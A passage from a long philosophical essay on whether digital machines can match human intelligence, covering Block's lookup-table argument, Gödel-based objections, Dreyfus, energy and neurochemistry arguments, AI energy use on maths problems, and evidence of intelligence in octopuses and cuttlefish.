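None of this defeats Block's argument, which requires only that his machine be logically possible. Someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything could add that the resources an intelligent machine needs must not grow exponentially. But Block seems to be right that this is a condition on how the machine works inside, and he was arguing that intelligence depends on how a machine works inside.

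But Block's argument excludes only lookup tables, and no real machine could hold one big enough. Choi uses arithmetic to show that the Chinese room's rulebook can't be a lookup table. Someone outside the room could ask for the product of any two numbers, and no finite book can list infinitely many answers. The book has to contain a method, such as a multiplication table for single digits with rules for carrying. Choi argues that the same goes for geography, history and hypothetical questions, which are just as open-ended.

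This proof needs an unlimited supply of questions, and an interrogator who has only an hour can type only so many digits. For a real test, it is again the impossible size of the table that forces the rulebook to generalise. Choi also proposes a measure of the difference between memorising and generalising:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\log_2 N}{C}$$

Here $N$ is the number of independent answers a system can give, meaning answers that can't be worked out from one another, and $C$ is the length of its complete description in bits. A table of single-digit products has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, so it scores about 0.01. A table for numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries and takes at least 70,000 bits, so it scores no more than 0.0002. The rules for long multiplication take about 800 bits and work for numbers of any length. They score about 0.8 for 100-digit numbers and 8 for 1,000-digit numbers,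 and the score keeps rising as the numbers get longer. In Choi's terms, a system "knows" a subject if $N$ can grow without limit while $C$ stays the same.

The measure captures what is wrong with Block's machine, which needs more storage for every new answer. But it sets a low bar for knowledge, because 800 bits of rules are enough to "know" multiplication. Oddly, it also implies that a circuit that adds numbers up to a certain length does not "know" addition, because longer numbers would need a bigger circuit. This is true even if the circuit gives exactly the same answers as a program that does "know" addition.

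Choi claims to refute Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for semantics, at least in subjects with correct and incorrect answers. The refutation relies on defining meaning in these subjects as the right choice and order of operations. Searle would not accept this definition, and Choi concedes that the account competes with Searle's position but does not refute it on its own terms. The argument about generalising does not need the definition. Whether or not anyone in the room understands Chinese, the rulebook must contain methods that give good answers to questions its writers never thought of, and that ability is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

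### Gödel's theorem

Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could establish that some part of thinking is beyond computers. Failing to find a program for a task doesn't prove that none exists, since someone might find one later. Mathematicians have proved that no program can do certain things. In 1936, for example, Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input.

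J. R. Lucas in 1961, and Roger Penrose in several books from 1989 onwards, tried to show that no computer program could match the human mind. They started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's theorem implies that for any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, there are true statements about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

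Gödel showed how to construct, for a system F, a statement G about numbers that encodes the claim "F cannot prove G". If F could prove G, it could also prove that it had a proof of G, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and since this is what G encodes, G is true.

The argument against machine minds goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some program can produce every mathematical truth that human mathematicians can come to know.
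2. The statements that the program can produce are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent, the program cannot produce F's Gödel statement G.
4. Human mathematicians can see that F is consistent, and so that G is true.
5. So they can know a truth that the program cannot produce, which contradicts the supposition.

Since this works for any program, Lucas and Penrose conclude that no program can match the human mind.

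Most critics reject the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To know that G itself is true, a mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but F would have to cover everything people can come to know in mathematics. Nobody has seen such a system, and it might be so complicated that nobody could tell whether it was consistent. Putnam made this objection in 1960.

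People also cannot take their own consistency for granted. Gottlob Frege spent years working out a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that the system contained a contradiction. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns what they can establish beyond doubt when they reason carefully. He later offered a version in which someone supposes "I am F", where F is a formal system, and derives a contradiction. In a 1995 review, Chalmers argued that the contradiction comes from assuming that people know their own reasoning is sound, and that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not people are machines.

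Unlike Chalmers's suggestion that AI need not be computational, this reply defends digital intelligence.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made fun of Lucas's argument in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. This does not make Lucas less intelligent than everyone else, just as a program's inability to prove its own Gödel statement does not show that it is less intelligent than a person who can.

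Unlike the Chinese room, this argument would set a limit on machine intelligence if it worked, because it describes something that people could do and programs could not. But it seems to show only that if people are equivalent to a consistent program, they cannot know that the program is consistent, and people could easily be machines that do not know their own program.

Even if an argument showed that some thought is not computation, some computation could still be thought, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If mathematicians did have an insight that no program could copy, a computer might still solve the same problems in another way. A computer that searched through all possible proofs could in principle find any proof that a mathematician can write out in full from stated axioms, although the search might take far too long to be useful.

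### Skills that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus based his objection on everyday skills instead of mathematics. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that AI researchers were wrong to assume that intelligent behaviour always follows rules, even unconscious ones. Learner drivers may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed. Experienced drivers change gear when it feels right. They often cannot say what rule they follow, and Dreyfus thought they do not follow one.

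Dreyfus saw two obstacles to writing such skills down. A rule applies only in certain circumstances, so a machine would need further rules for when to apply it, and then rules for applying those. People also rely on an enormous amount of background knowledge that they never put into words. Schank's program could answer whether the customer ate the hamburger, but Dreyfus pointed out that it could not answer whether the waitress wore clothes or walked forwards.

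Dreyfus was largely right about programs that consist of hand-written rules. One of the best, MYCIN, diagnosed bacterial blood infections using rules that its designers took from interviews with doctors. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it performed almost as well as human experts, but only in that field. Programs meant to reason about any subject ran into difficulty because the number of possible inferences exploded and the computers lacked common sense.

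A digital computer might still have these skills. Turing had already considered a similar argument in 1950, and distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, such as "Stop if you see red lights", from laws of behaviour, such as "If you pinch him he will squeak". Even if people have no complete set of rules of conduct, they may still obey laws of behaviour, which a computer might be able to reproduce.

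Such laws can also be very hard to discover. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried.

Learning networks rely on this difference between the rules someone can state and the rules a computer follows. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a face. Programmers start with a network of simple units whose connections have random strengths. They show it an example, compare its output with the right answer and let an algorithm adjust every connection slightly to reduce the error. After a great many examples, the network can often recognise faces it has never seen. The computer follows exact rules throughout, but these are rules for adding, multiplying and adjusting numbers and do not mention faces.

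Language models acquire some background knowledge in a similar way. In Choi's example, a model completing "The cat sat on the" gives a high probability to "mat" or "chair" and a negligible one to "coffee", although no part of the model is dedicated to checking what a cat can sit on.

In the 1992 edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus accepted that networks do not need explicit rules, but he now doubted that they would generalise as people do. There are many ways to extend a set of examples to new cases, and he thought that the human way depends on human bodies and needs. He liked the story, which may be a legend, of a network that seemed to have learned to pick out photographs of tanks hidden in a forest but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The worry is reasonable, but it is no longer an argument that every program must fail, because it concerns how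 well particular networks generalise, which people can test.

### Whether mathematics can model a mind

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think that learning networks must fail as well. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), they argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument, which in short is this:

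1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict the behaviour of complex systems accurately enough.
4. So human-level AI is impossible.

A complex system, in their sense, is hard to predict because its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two of its history, and because averaging over space and time loses information about it. They say even an approximate model fails because its errors grow exponentially. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine.

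Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse what is impossible with what nobody yet knows how to do. Well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, and a proof rules out a program that solves Turing's halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof about complex systems. They often write that "existing" mathematics or "known" models cannot model these systems, and they rely on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to exclude a future breakthrough. Some of the experts on complex systems they cite disagree and call such systems "algorithmic".

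He also denies that AI has to emulate a brain. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and a computer could likewise do what the brain does by another method. This is a good reply to the first premise, though it does not show that anyone will find such a method.

His best reply is that the model does not have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable either. People get by with very incomplete models of the world, and they misunderstand puns and react badly in emergencies. Since human abilities vary, a machine only has to perform within the human range.

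The growth of errors is also less of a problem than it sounds. Small errors in a weather simulation grow until its forecast for a particular day next month is useless, but the simulation still produces realistic weather. Similarly, a simulated brain could diverge from the original and be just as intelligent, as could a brain with imperfect chips in place of neurons.

Landgrebe and Smith also made the testable claim that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. Later models converse far better. Of all these objections, theirs addresses intelligence most directly, but at most it shows that copying a brain is very difficult with current mathematics.

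### What philosophers believe

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers about two of these topics. About 67% accepted or leaned towards the view that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, and about 18% thought that it does. Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, but only about 33% favoured it, against 22% for dualism and 13% for the identity theory. Neither question was about intelligence, so a philosopher could agree with Searle about the Chinese room, reject functionalism about consciousness, and still expect computers to outdo people at every intellectual task.

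## Energy and chemistry as limits on what can replace a brain

Some philosophers agree with functionalists that what matters about a mental state is its role, but argue that very few materials can fill that role. Similarly, a corkscrew can be made of steel or hard plastic, but not butter. Searle allowed that a computer might answer questions as well as a Chinese speaker while understanding nothing. These philosophers doubt that a computer could do everything a brain does, at least with any amount of energy that people could supply.

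### Thagard's argument from energy

A Turing machine has an endless tape and no power supply, but real brains and computers need energy. The human brain is only about 2% of the body's weight and uses around 20% of its energy. The philosopher Paul Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, builds an argument on this need:

1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
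2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard admits that this is not a strict deduction, because if A depends on B and B depends on C, A may not depend on C. For example, a letter's arrival depends on a van, and the van depends on its power source, but the words in the letter are the same whether the van runs on diesel or electricity.

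Thagard later explains that "A depends on B" means that changes in B cause important changes in A. So the third step is plausible, since a different chip can run the same program faster or with less energy. But the fourth step does not follow from it. Substrate independence is a claim about which materials can support intelligence, and a material that requires more energy for thinking can still support it, unless it requires more than anyone could ever supply. Thagard's conclusion is more modest than his fourth step. He says that substrate independence fails in important real cases, but that AI is not impossible and engineers might achieve it while ignoring how human minds work.

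Thagard cites an estimate from 2020 that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, about as much as a nuclear power plant produces. The brain uses about 20 watts, which is 25 million times less. He also describes IBM's TrueNorth, a digital chip with a million simple artificial neurons that uses only 70 milliwatts. Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 86,000 of these chips, which would use about 6 kilowatts. This calculation leaves out the energy for communication between chips, and TrueNorth's neurons are much simpler than real ones. Still, it suggests that much of the half gigawatt is due to the particular kind of computer and not to digital computing in general.

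Thagard also rejects the thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces neurons with chips one at a time. Chips are larger than the groups of neurons they would replace, work at different speeds and run on electricity instead of glucose. He compares them to artificial hearts, which surgeons still used only as temporary replacements decades after first implanting the Jarvik heart in 1982. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will perform the operation, but they are mostly problems of making chips share a skull and a blood supply with neurons, which a computer in a data centre does not have to do.

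### What a neuron does besides firing

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that what neurons actually do puts much tighter limits on what could replace them than a simple model of the neuron would. In that model, a neuron adds up the signals that reach it and either fires an electrical pulse, called a spike, or does not. A chip could easily replace a neuron that did only this, but Cao argues that neuroscience has left the model behind.

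Neurons also communicate by chemistry. Some release nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through the surrounding tissue, so it can affect nearby cells that have no connection to the neuron that released it. Neurons also respond to signals from ATP, the molecule in which cells store energy, and from adenosine, which is left over when ATP breaks down. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking adenosine receptors.

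Glial cells, which biologists once saw mainly as support for neurons, take part too. In fruit flies, glial cells called astrocytes directly control some behaviour, including startle responses and movement towards or away from chemicals. Neurons also change their own state, and Cao counts these changes as part of a neuron's output because they affect how it will respond to later signals.

A chip that copied only a neuron's spikes would not be a functional duplicate of the neuron, because it would miss signals that the neuron detects, fail to send others, and learn differently or not at all.

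A computer could simulate the chemistry instead, but Cao points out that simulating the interaction of just two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. Although computers may be universal in theory, she says, some simulations can be inefficient by so many orders of magnitude that they are physically impossible in the time and space available. This is the strongest impossibility claim in the energy and chemistry arguments, and whether it holds depends on how much detail the simulation needs.

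A simulation can represent nitric oxide without a real gas by storing its concentration at each place as a number. If only the concentration matters, the simulation can ignore the individual molecules. Similar shortcuts exist for spikes. In one standard model, simulating a piece of a neuron for a millisecond takes about 1,200 arithmetic operations, but the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich devised a model that reproduces many of the same firing patterns with 13. His model does not cover the rest of the brain's chemistry, and nobody knows whether equally good shortcuts exist for it.

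Cao's doubts are about the whole range of mental states in a normally functioning brain. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter to them, and she acknowledges striking successes with artificial networks, for instance in modelling vision. She also warns against concluding that two processes are the same just because they give the same answer. That warning is sensible for mental states, but a machine does not need to share a mathematician's mental states to solve the mathematician's problems. Her argument also does not settle whether many specific abilities could add up to general intelligence.

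### Why evolution might have made brains hard to copy

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) offers an explanation of why the brain's material would matter so much. Her example is a person who signals with one arm. Each signal carries one bit if the code uses only two positions, up and down, and four bits if the receiver can tell 16 angles apart. But with 16 angles, a slight wobble can turn one signal into another, and the code is hard to transfer to something that lacks the arm's range of movement, such as a lamp that can only be on or off.

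Digital computers use the simpler kind of code, in which a transistor's exact voltage doesn't matter as long as it falls in the range for 0 or the range for 1. Engineers use extra energy to run fans that stop heat from disturbing it. This makes computers reliable and lets the same program run on very different machines, but it wastes most of what the material could do. Chirimuuta argues that because neurons take a lot of energy to build and maintain, evolution would have favoured brains that avoid this waste by using as many physical properties of living cells as possible, and that such brains would be very difficult to reproduce in anything else.

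Chirimuuta calls a system "practically medium independent" if it has a formal description that meets two conditions. People must be able to implement it in a fundamentally different material with realistic resources, and it must account for everything the system is known to do. Today's artificial neural networks meet the first condition but not the second, because they leave out the brain's chemistry. A description of every molecule in the brain might meet the second condition but not the first. She doubts that any description of the brain meets both.

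Another philosopher, Zoe Drayson, has defended the older idea of medium independence against arguments of this kind. Neural tissue affects how the brain processes information, but if the brain is performing a computation, other materials could in principle perform the same one. Chirimuuta replies that this possibility is not much use if the alternative would take a data centre the size of Asia. They can both be right, because Drayson is talking about what is possible in principle and Chirimuuta about what people could build.

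The argument from evolution is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the brain's detail matters. Brains also had to evolve to keep working when their temperature changes, their molecules wear out and some of their cells die, which favours designs that don't depend on every detail. Chirimuuta herself wrote in 2018, in a passage that Cao quotes, that biological systems keep their functions despite constant disturbance. She cites a simulation of part of the visual cortex in which an extremely simplified model did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out whether a digital model of the brain's chemistry is only beyond current technology or would need cosmic resources.

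Chirimuuta concludes that "human-like" artificial general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. By "human-like" she means having the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, because the machine approximates how the brain works. Her argument does not rule out digital networks with an "alien" form of information processing that people might want to call intelligence. Such a machine could still count as human-level AI, because human-level AI is defined only by the tasks it can do.

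### Biological computationalism

In 2025 the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed a related view, biological computationalism, which they summarise in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). They say the brain computes, but differently from a conventional computer. It combines discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. It has no clear boundary between software and hardware, so a change to the material changes the computation. Its need to save energy also shapes what it can represent and how it learns.

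*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that Milinkovic and Aru's theory would allow a non-biological machine to be conscious if it had the right kind of organisation, and they say they are not making a "biology or nothing" argument. But such a machine might have to be a new kind of physical system rather than a digital computer with a better program.

Their theory is mainly about consciousness, although they sometimes extend it to "mind-like cognition". They accept that digital systems can become more capable. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that they do not fully establish why these features should be essential to consciousness rather than incidental to how biology produces it. The objection is stronger for intelligence, because machines without any of these features already solve difficult problems. On their view, a digital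 computer cannot compute the way the brain does, but this matters for intelligence only if there is no other way to get the same results.

### The energy it takes to solve a maths problem

Brains and computers are often compared by how much power they use. Chirimuuta quotes one such comparison, between the brain's 17 watts and the 2 megawatts of a large computing cluster. The quotation puts the difference at six orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 120,000, which is five. A cluster can also serve many people at once, so it is fairer to compare the energy each uses on the same task.

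One suitable task is a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for high-school students. Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. In 12 minutes, a brain that runs at 20 watts uses

$$20\ \text{W} \times 0.2\ \text{h} = 4\ \text{Wh}$$

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured the energy that language models use on these problems. Among models that scored above 80%, each correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours, depending on the model and the hardware. This covers only the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the work. In Google's data centres, the total is about 1.7 times as much once it includes the rest of each server, idle machines and cooling. If the same ratio applies here, the range is

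$$1.5 \times 1.7 \approx 2.6\ \text{Wh} \quad \text{to} \quad 50 \times 1.7 = 85\ \text{Wh}$$

So the AI systems used between about two thirds as much energy as the brain and 21 times as much. Other reasonable ways to count give different answers:

| What the figure covers | Energy per problem (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Brain of a contestant who solves all 15 problems | 4 |
| Brain of a contestant who solves 5, per correct answer | 12 |
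| Whole body of a contestant who solves all 15 | 20 |
| AI, GPUs only, per correct answer | 1.5–50 |
| AI, with servers, idle machines and cooling | 2.6–85 |
| AI on a server without shared use, per attempt | 87 |

The last figure comes from *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), which measured 313 kilojoules per AIME problem for a whole server. Yang and Armour kept their processors busy with many requests at once, which lowers the energy used per problem, so a lightly used system would use more. They measured only models whose parameters are public, and the most capable models may use more or less energy.

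These figures exclude the energy used to learn mathematics. Training a large model takes a great deal of electricity, but that electricity is spread across all of its users. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that a typical reply from a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain running at 20 watts uses more than 3,000 kilowatt-hours in the 18 years before the exam, though the person learns much else in that time.

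Brains use less energy than AI agents on some longer tasks. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports that an AI agent used about 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 watt-hours, to complete one task from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in software projects. A brain would take more than 41 hours to use that much energy, far longer than a programmer would normally need for the task. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, gives a lower figure of 150 watt-hours for a task delegated to a coding agent, with a range of 60 to 290. A brain would use 150 watt-hours in seven and a half hours.

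The lower figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single source and estimates for coding agents rely heavily on guesses. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather found that 96% of the text his coding agent processed was text it had already read. He did not know how much energy this rereading took, so he assumed it took 10% as much as reading new text, because AI companies charge about 10% as much for it.

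Energy use also changes quickly. According to Bahi, Google reported that the energy for its median text prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. A comparison of current machines with the brain therefore can't establish how much energy digital systems must use, but it is enough to refute any claim that they always need thousands of times as much energy as a brain to do the same intellectual work.

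### Matching a brain's abilities without copying it

The estimate that a brain-sized artificial network would need half a gigawatt is for imitating a brain. It is consistent with a model solving an AIME problem using a few watt-hours, because the model does not solve the problem by imitating a brain.

Sandberg (2016) made this distinction in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, a reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss had estimated that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times the 10 watts he attributed to the brain. He calculated that computers would take about 120 years to catch up if their efficiency doubled every three years.

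Sandberg replied that such estimates depend on how many operations per second someone attributes to the brain. He cites one estimate as low as 10<sup>13</sup>, and had himself used figures up to 10<sup>25</sup> to be on the safe side. If the energy per operation is fixed, a digital equivalent of the brain would need a trillion times as much power under the highest figure as under the lowest.

He also pointed out that the energy a task takes depends on how a system does it. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, but a person might need an hour because they handle each item with slow, very general mental processes. Simulating a person would therefore be a poor way to make a computer sort faster. The brain proves that 20 watts can be enough for human intelligence, but other systems could need far more or far less. Yang and Armour's results support this, since models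 that all scored above 80% differed by a factor of 33 in energy used per correct answer.

An argument from energy could show that no digital system can match human intelligence only if it set a minimum energy for every possible method. Physics sets a minimum for erasing information, known as Landauer's limit, but it is extremely low. In one simple model of a neuron, each spike loses about one bit of information. Sandberg calculates that the minimum power needed to replace this information processing is less than a billionth of a watt if the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons each fire once a second. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound. Real computers use vastly more power, and nobody knows how many bits a system has to erase to think.

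Unless the minimum energy requirement is higher, Thagard's argument shows only that the material affects how much energy a system uses. The arguments from chemistry are a more serious problem for Chalmers's plan to reach AI by emulating a brain. If Cao and Chirimuuta are right about how much detail matters, a faithful digital copy could be impractical or even physically impossible. But their arguments don't apply to a machine that reaches the same abilities by other means, and Thagard, Cao and Chirimuuta each leave open some possibility of such a machine.

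Energy may still limit how widely people can use such machines. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each asked for twenty short answers and delegated ten tasks to AI agents every day, the average power demand would be about 63 gigawatts. That is close to the projected demand of all the world's data centres in 2026.

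## Octopuses and birds: intelligence in differently built brains

Putnam's argument mentioned octopuses without comparing their brains with those of mammals, but biologists now know enough about octopuses and crows to make that comparison. Octopus brains have a completely different plan from mammal brains. Crow brains share the basic vertebrate plan but lack a layered cortex, the part of the mammal brain that people most often associate with reasoning. If both animals can still solve new problems, intelligence does not depend on the layout of a mammal's brain.

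### The octopus nervous system

A common octopus has about 500 million neurons. *The Mind of an Octopus*, by the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2017), reports that this is close to the range of dogs and that octopuses and their relatives have much larger nervous systems than any other invertebrates.

Most of these neurons are outside the brain. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* puts three fifths of them, about 300 million, in the arms and only 45 to 50 million in the brain. Most of the rest are in the optic lobes, which process what the eyes see. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect these three parts, whereas a single human optic nerve has about a million.

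Much of the work of moving an octopus's arm has to happen in the arm itself. Each sucker may have 10,000 neurons for taste and touch, and a surgically removed arm can still reach and grasp. When an octopus pulls in a piece of food, one wave of muscle activity starts at the tip of the arm and another at the base, and the arm bends where they meet, as if it had an elbow.

*Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* describes an arrangement in which the octopus's brain sends out a general command and circuits in the arm determine the details. The spinal cord of a vertebrate does something similar when it controls reflexes or the rhythm of walking. This arrangement is less exotic than having nine brains, one for each arm and one in the middle, as people sometimes say an octopus does.

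### How separate the octopus's evolution was

Godfrey-Smith calls octopuses, squid and cuttlefish (the cephalopods) "an entirely independent experiment in the evolution of large brains and complex behavior". He dates their last common ancestor with humans to about 600 million years ago, and thinks it was probably a flattened, worm-like animal with a simple nervous system and not much of a brain. *Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror to localize a reward* (Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more cautious date of over 520 million years ago. On either date, large brains evolved separately in the two lineages.

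The experiment may not have been entirely independent, because the worm already had neurons and may have had some mental abilities too. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* makes this case for working memory, the ability to hold something in mind for a short time. In some of the studies it describes, octopuses learned to turn left or right at the end of a passage, depending on what they had seen at the start. They usually turned correctly even after delays of up to two minutes.

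But these octopuses kept one eye or their body against the wall on the side where they would turn, so they may have relied partly on posture instead of memory. Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether learning from reward and punishment evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates or began in their common ancestor. If it began in the ancestor, the ability evolved only once, but octopuses and vertebrates still evolved very different large brains that use it.

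### Steering an arm through a maze

The zoologist Martin Wells thought that an octopus could not combine what it sees with information about where its arm is. Researchers have not found a clear map of the body, like the one mammals have, in the octopus's higher motor centres, and this seemed to support his view.

Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues (2011), in *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm*, tested whether an octopus can guide an arm by sight. They used a transparent maze that led to three compartments. The octopus could see which compartment held the food but had to reach it with a single arm. The arm had to leave the water on the way, so its suckers could not taste where the food was.

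Six of the seven octopuses learned to do this, according to NeuroDojo's *hand hand hand hand hand hand hand hand* (2011), a post on a researcher's blog. When the experimenters blacked out the maze, the octopuses did no better than chance, so they must have been relying on sight. They were slow, and none learned the task in fewer than 60 trials. Godfrey-Smith adds that the arm also seemed to feel its own way along, so the brain may have chosen only the general route.

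*Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, an article from the Japanese research institute OIST, describes a later study by Gutnick's team of where the learning happens. Six octopuses put one arm into an opaque Y-shaped maze and had to learn whether the food was on the left or the right. Another six had to learn whether to choose a rough tube or a smooth one. Both sides contained food, but a net blocked it on the wrong side, so the octopuses could not find the correct side by taste alone. Five octopuses in each group succeeded, and they could then do the task with arms they had not used before. The learning must therefore have happened in the brain rather than separately in each arm.

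The samples are small, and the tasks require little more than linking a direction or a texture with food. The results still matter because they show that an animal with no known body map in its motor centres can do something that might have seemed to require one.

### Learning by watching

*Observational Learning in Octopus vulgaris* (Fiorito and Scotto, 1992) reports the most disputed octopus experiment. The experimenters used fish and electric shocks to train some octopuses to attack a red ball and others to attack a white one. Untrained octopuses watched these demonstrators from the next tank. When tested alone, the observers consistently chose the same colour as their demonstrators. They learned faster than the demonstrators had, and kept choosing that colour for five days without further training.

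An existing preference for red might explain why octopuses chose a red ball, but it cannot explain why those that watched a white ball being attacked went on to choose white. Reports also differ on how strongly untrained octopuses prefer red. *Armed But Not Dangerous* (Stewart, 1997) reports that they preferred it by more than three to one from the outset, while *A Review of Simultaneous Visual Discrimination as a Method of Training Octopuses* (Boal, 1996) reports that they chose it 53% of the time on the first day and 78% on the fifth.

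The psychologist Gerald Biederman's objection applies to both colours. Octopuses are reluctant to attack unfamiliar things, and the observers may only have got used to one of the balls by watching another octopus grab it repeatedly. If so, they learned something by watching, but not that attacking the ball leads to food.

Critics also doubted that an animal would have an ability it never uses in nature. Octopuses live alone and never know their parents, so they have little opportunity to learn from each other. But octopuses can do other things that seem useless to a solitary animal, such as tell people apart, which weakens this objection. In an experiment that Godfrey-Smith describes, one keeper fed eight giant Pacific octopuses and another touched them with a bristly stick. After two weeks, all eight treated the two keepers differently, although both wore the same uniform.

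Boal raises a more basic problem, which is that an experimenter in view of an octopus can unintentionally give away the answer. Fiorito and Scotto presented the balls to the demonstrators by hand. Boal found no study of this kind of learning in octopuses that excluded every such cue. In one of her own experiments, she hid behind barriers until the octopus had chosen, and none of her four animals learned, though this may have been because they strongly preferred one of the two objects. She still concluded that octopuses probably can learn to choose between two objects.

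Another team repeated the observation experiment and got similar results, but it published only an abstract and appears to have used almost the same procedure. So there is fairly good evidence that octopuses can learn which of two objects to attack, but not that they can learn this by watching each other.

### Finding a crab with a mirror

In the experiment by Kieseler and colleagues, the octopus started in a small chamber that opened towards a mirror. The experimenters projected a moving image of a crab onto the left or right of the wall behind the octopus, which could see the image only in the mirror. To get a real crab, the octopus had to go to the correct side of the back wall, not to the reflection.

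After 10 to 12 training trials each with a live crab in a jar, three octopuses chose the correct side in 22 of 30 trials (73%) in the main test. In more than half of the correct trials, they climbed over the side wall of the chamber, away from the reflection and towards a place they could not yet see.

This might mean that the octopuses had an internal map of the tank and used the mirror to locate the crab on it. Or they might have learned only that a crab on one side of the mirror means food on that side of the tank. Kieseler and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because all three octopuses chose correctly on the first test trial, but they say that their experiment cannot rule out the second. Three animals that guessed would all choose correctly one time in eight, and one of the octopuses went to the right in seven of its eight trials. A better test would be to move the mirror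 and see whether the octopuses still found the crab.

### Coconut shells and hunting parties

In 2009 the biologists Julian Finn, Tom Tregenza and Mark Norman reported watching more than 20 veined octopuses on the seabed off Indonesia. Some of the octopuses carried coconut shell halves under their bodies, walking stiffly on their arms, and later hid inside the shells. A shell gives no protection while the octopus is carrying it, and the walk is slow and exposed. The biologists counted this as tool use because the octopus accepts these disadvantages in order to have shelter later.

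A sceptic can reply that many animals gather materials for later use by instinct, as birds do when they build nests. Octopuses probably sheltered in large clam shells long before people threw coconuts into the sea, so they may have extended an old habit to coconut shells. It would be better evidence of planning if the octopuses carried shells more often when heading somewhere without shelter, but nobody tested this.

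In a 2024 study, Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues filmed 13 hunting groups in the Red Sea, each with one day octopus and several fish, and tracked how each animal's movements affected the others. Goatfish did most of the exploring and had the most influence on where the group went, while the octopus mainly determined whether and when the group moved. The octopus sometimes used an arm to hit fish, most often groupers, which tended to wait for food without helping to find it.

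This suggests that octopuses adjust to what their partners are doing, even though they live alone. But they could do this without understanding cooperation. An octopus would behave much the same way if it followed fish that found prey and hit fish that got in its way. Tracking which animals influenced the group cannot establish what any of them knew.

### Cuttlefish that wait

*Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues, 2021) adapted a well-known test in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Six cuttlefish saw two chambers, one with a food they liked and the other with a food they liked more. They had learned that a symbol on each door showed whether it would open at once, after a delay or never. If a cuttlefish went to one chamber, the experimenters removed the food from the other.

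The cuttlefish waited between 50 and 130 seconds for the better food when the door was going to open, according to Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'*. When the door was never going to open, they took the other food. Those that waited longer also tended to learn faster in a separate test. *Waiting for a better possibility* reports a similar link between self-control and other abilities in chimpanzees, but six cuttlefish are too few to establish such a link in cuttlefish. Two more refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks*.

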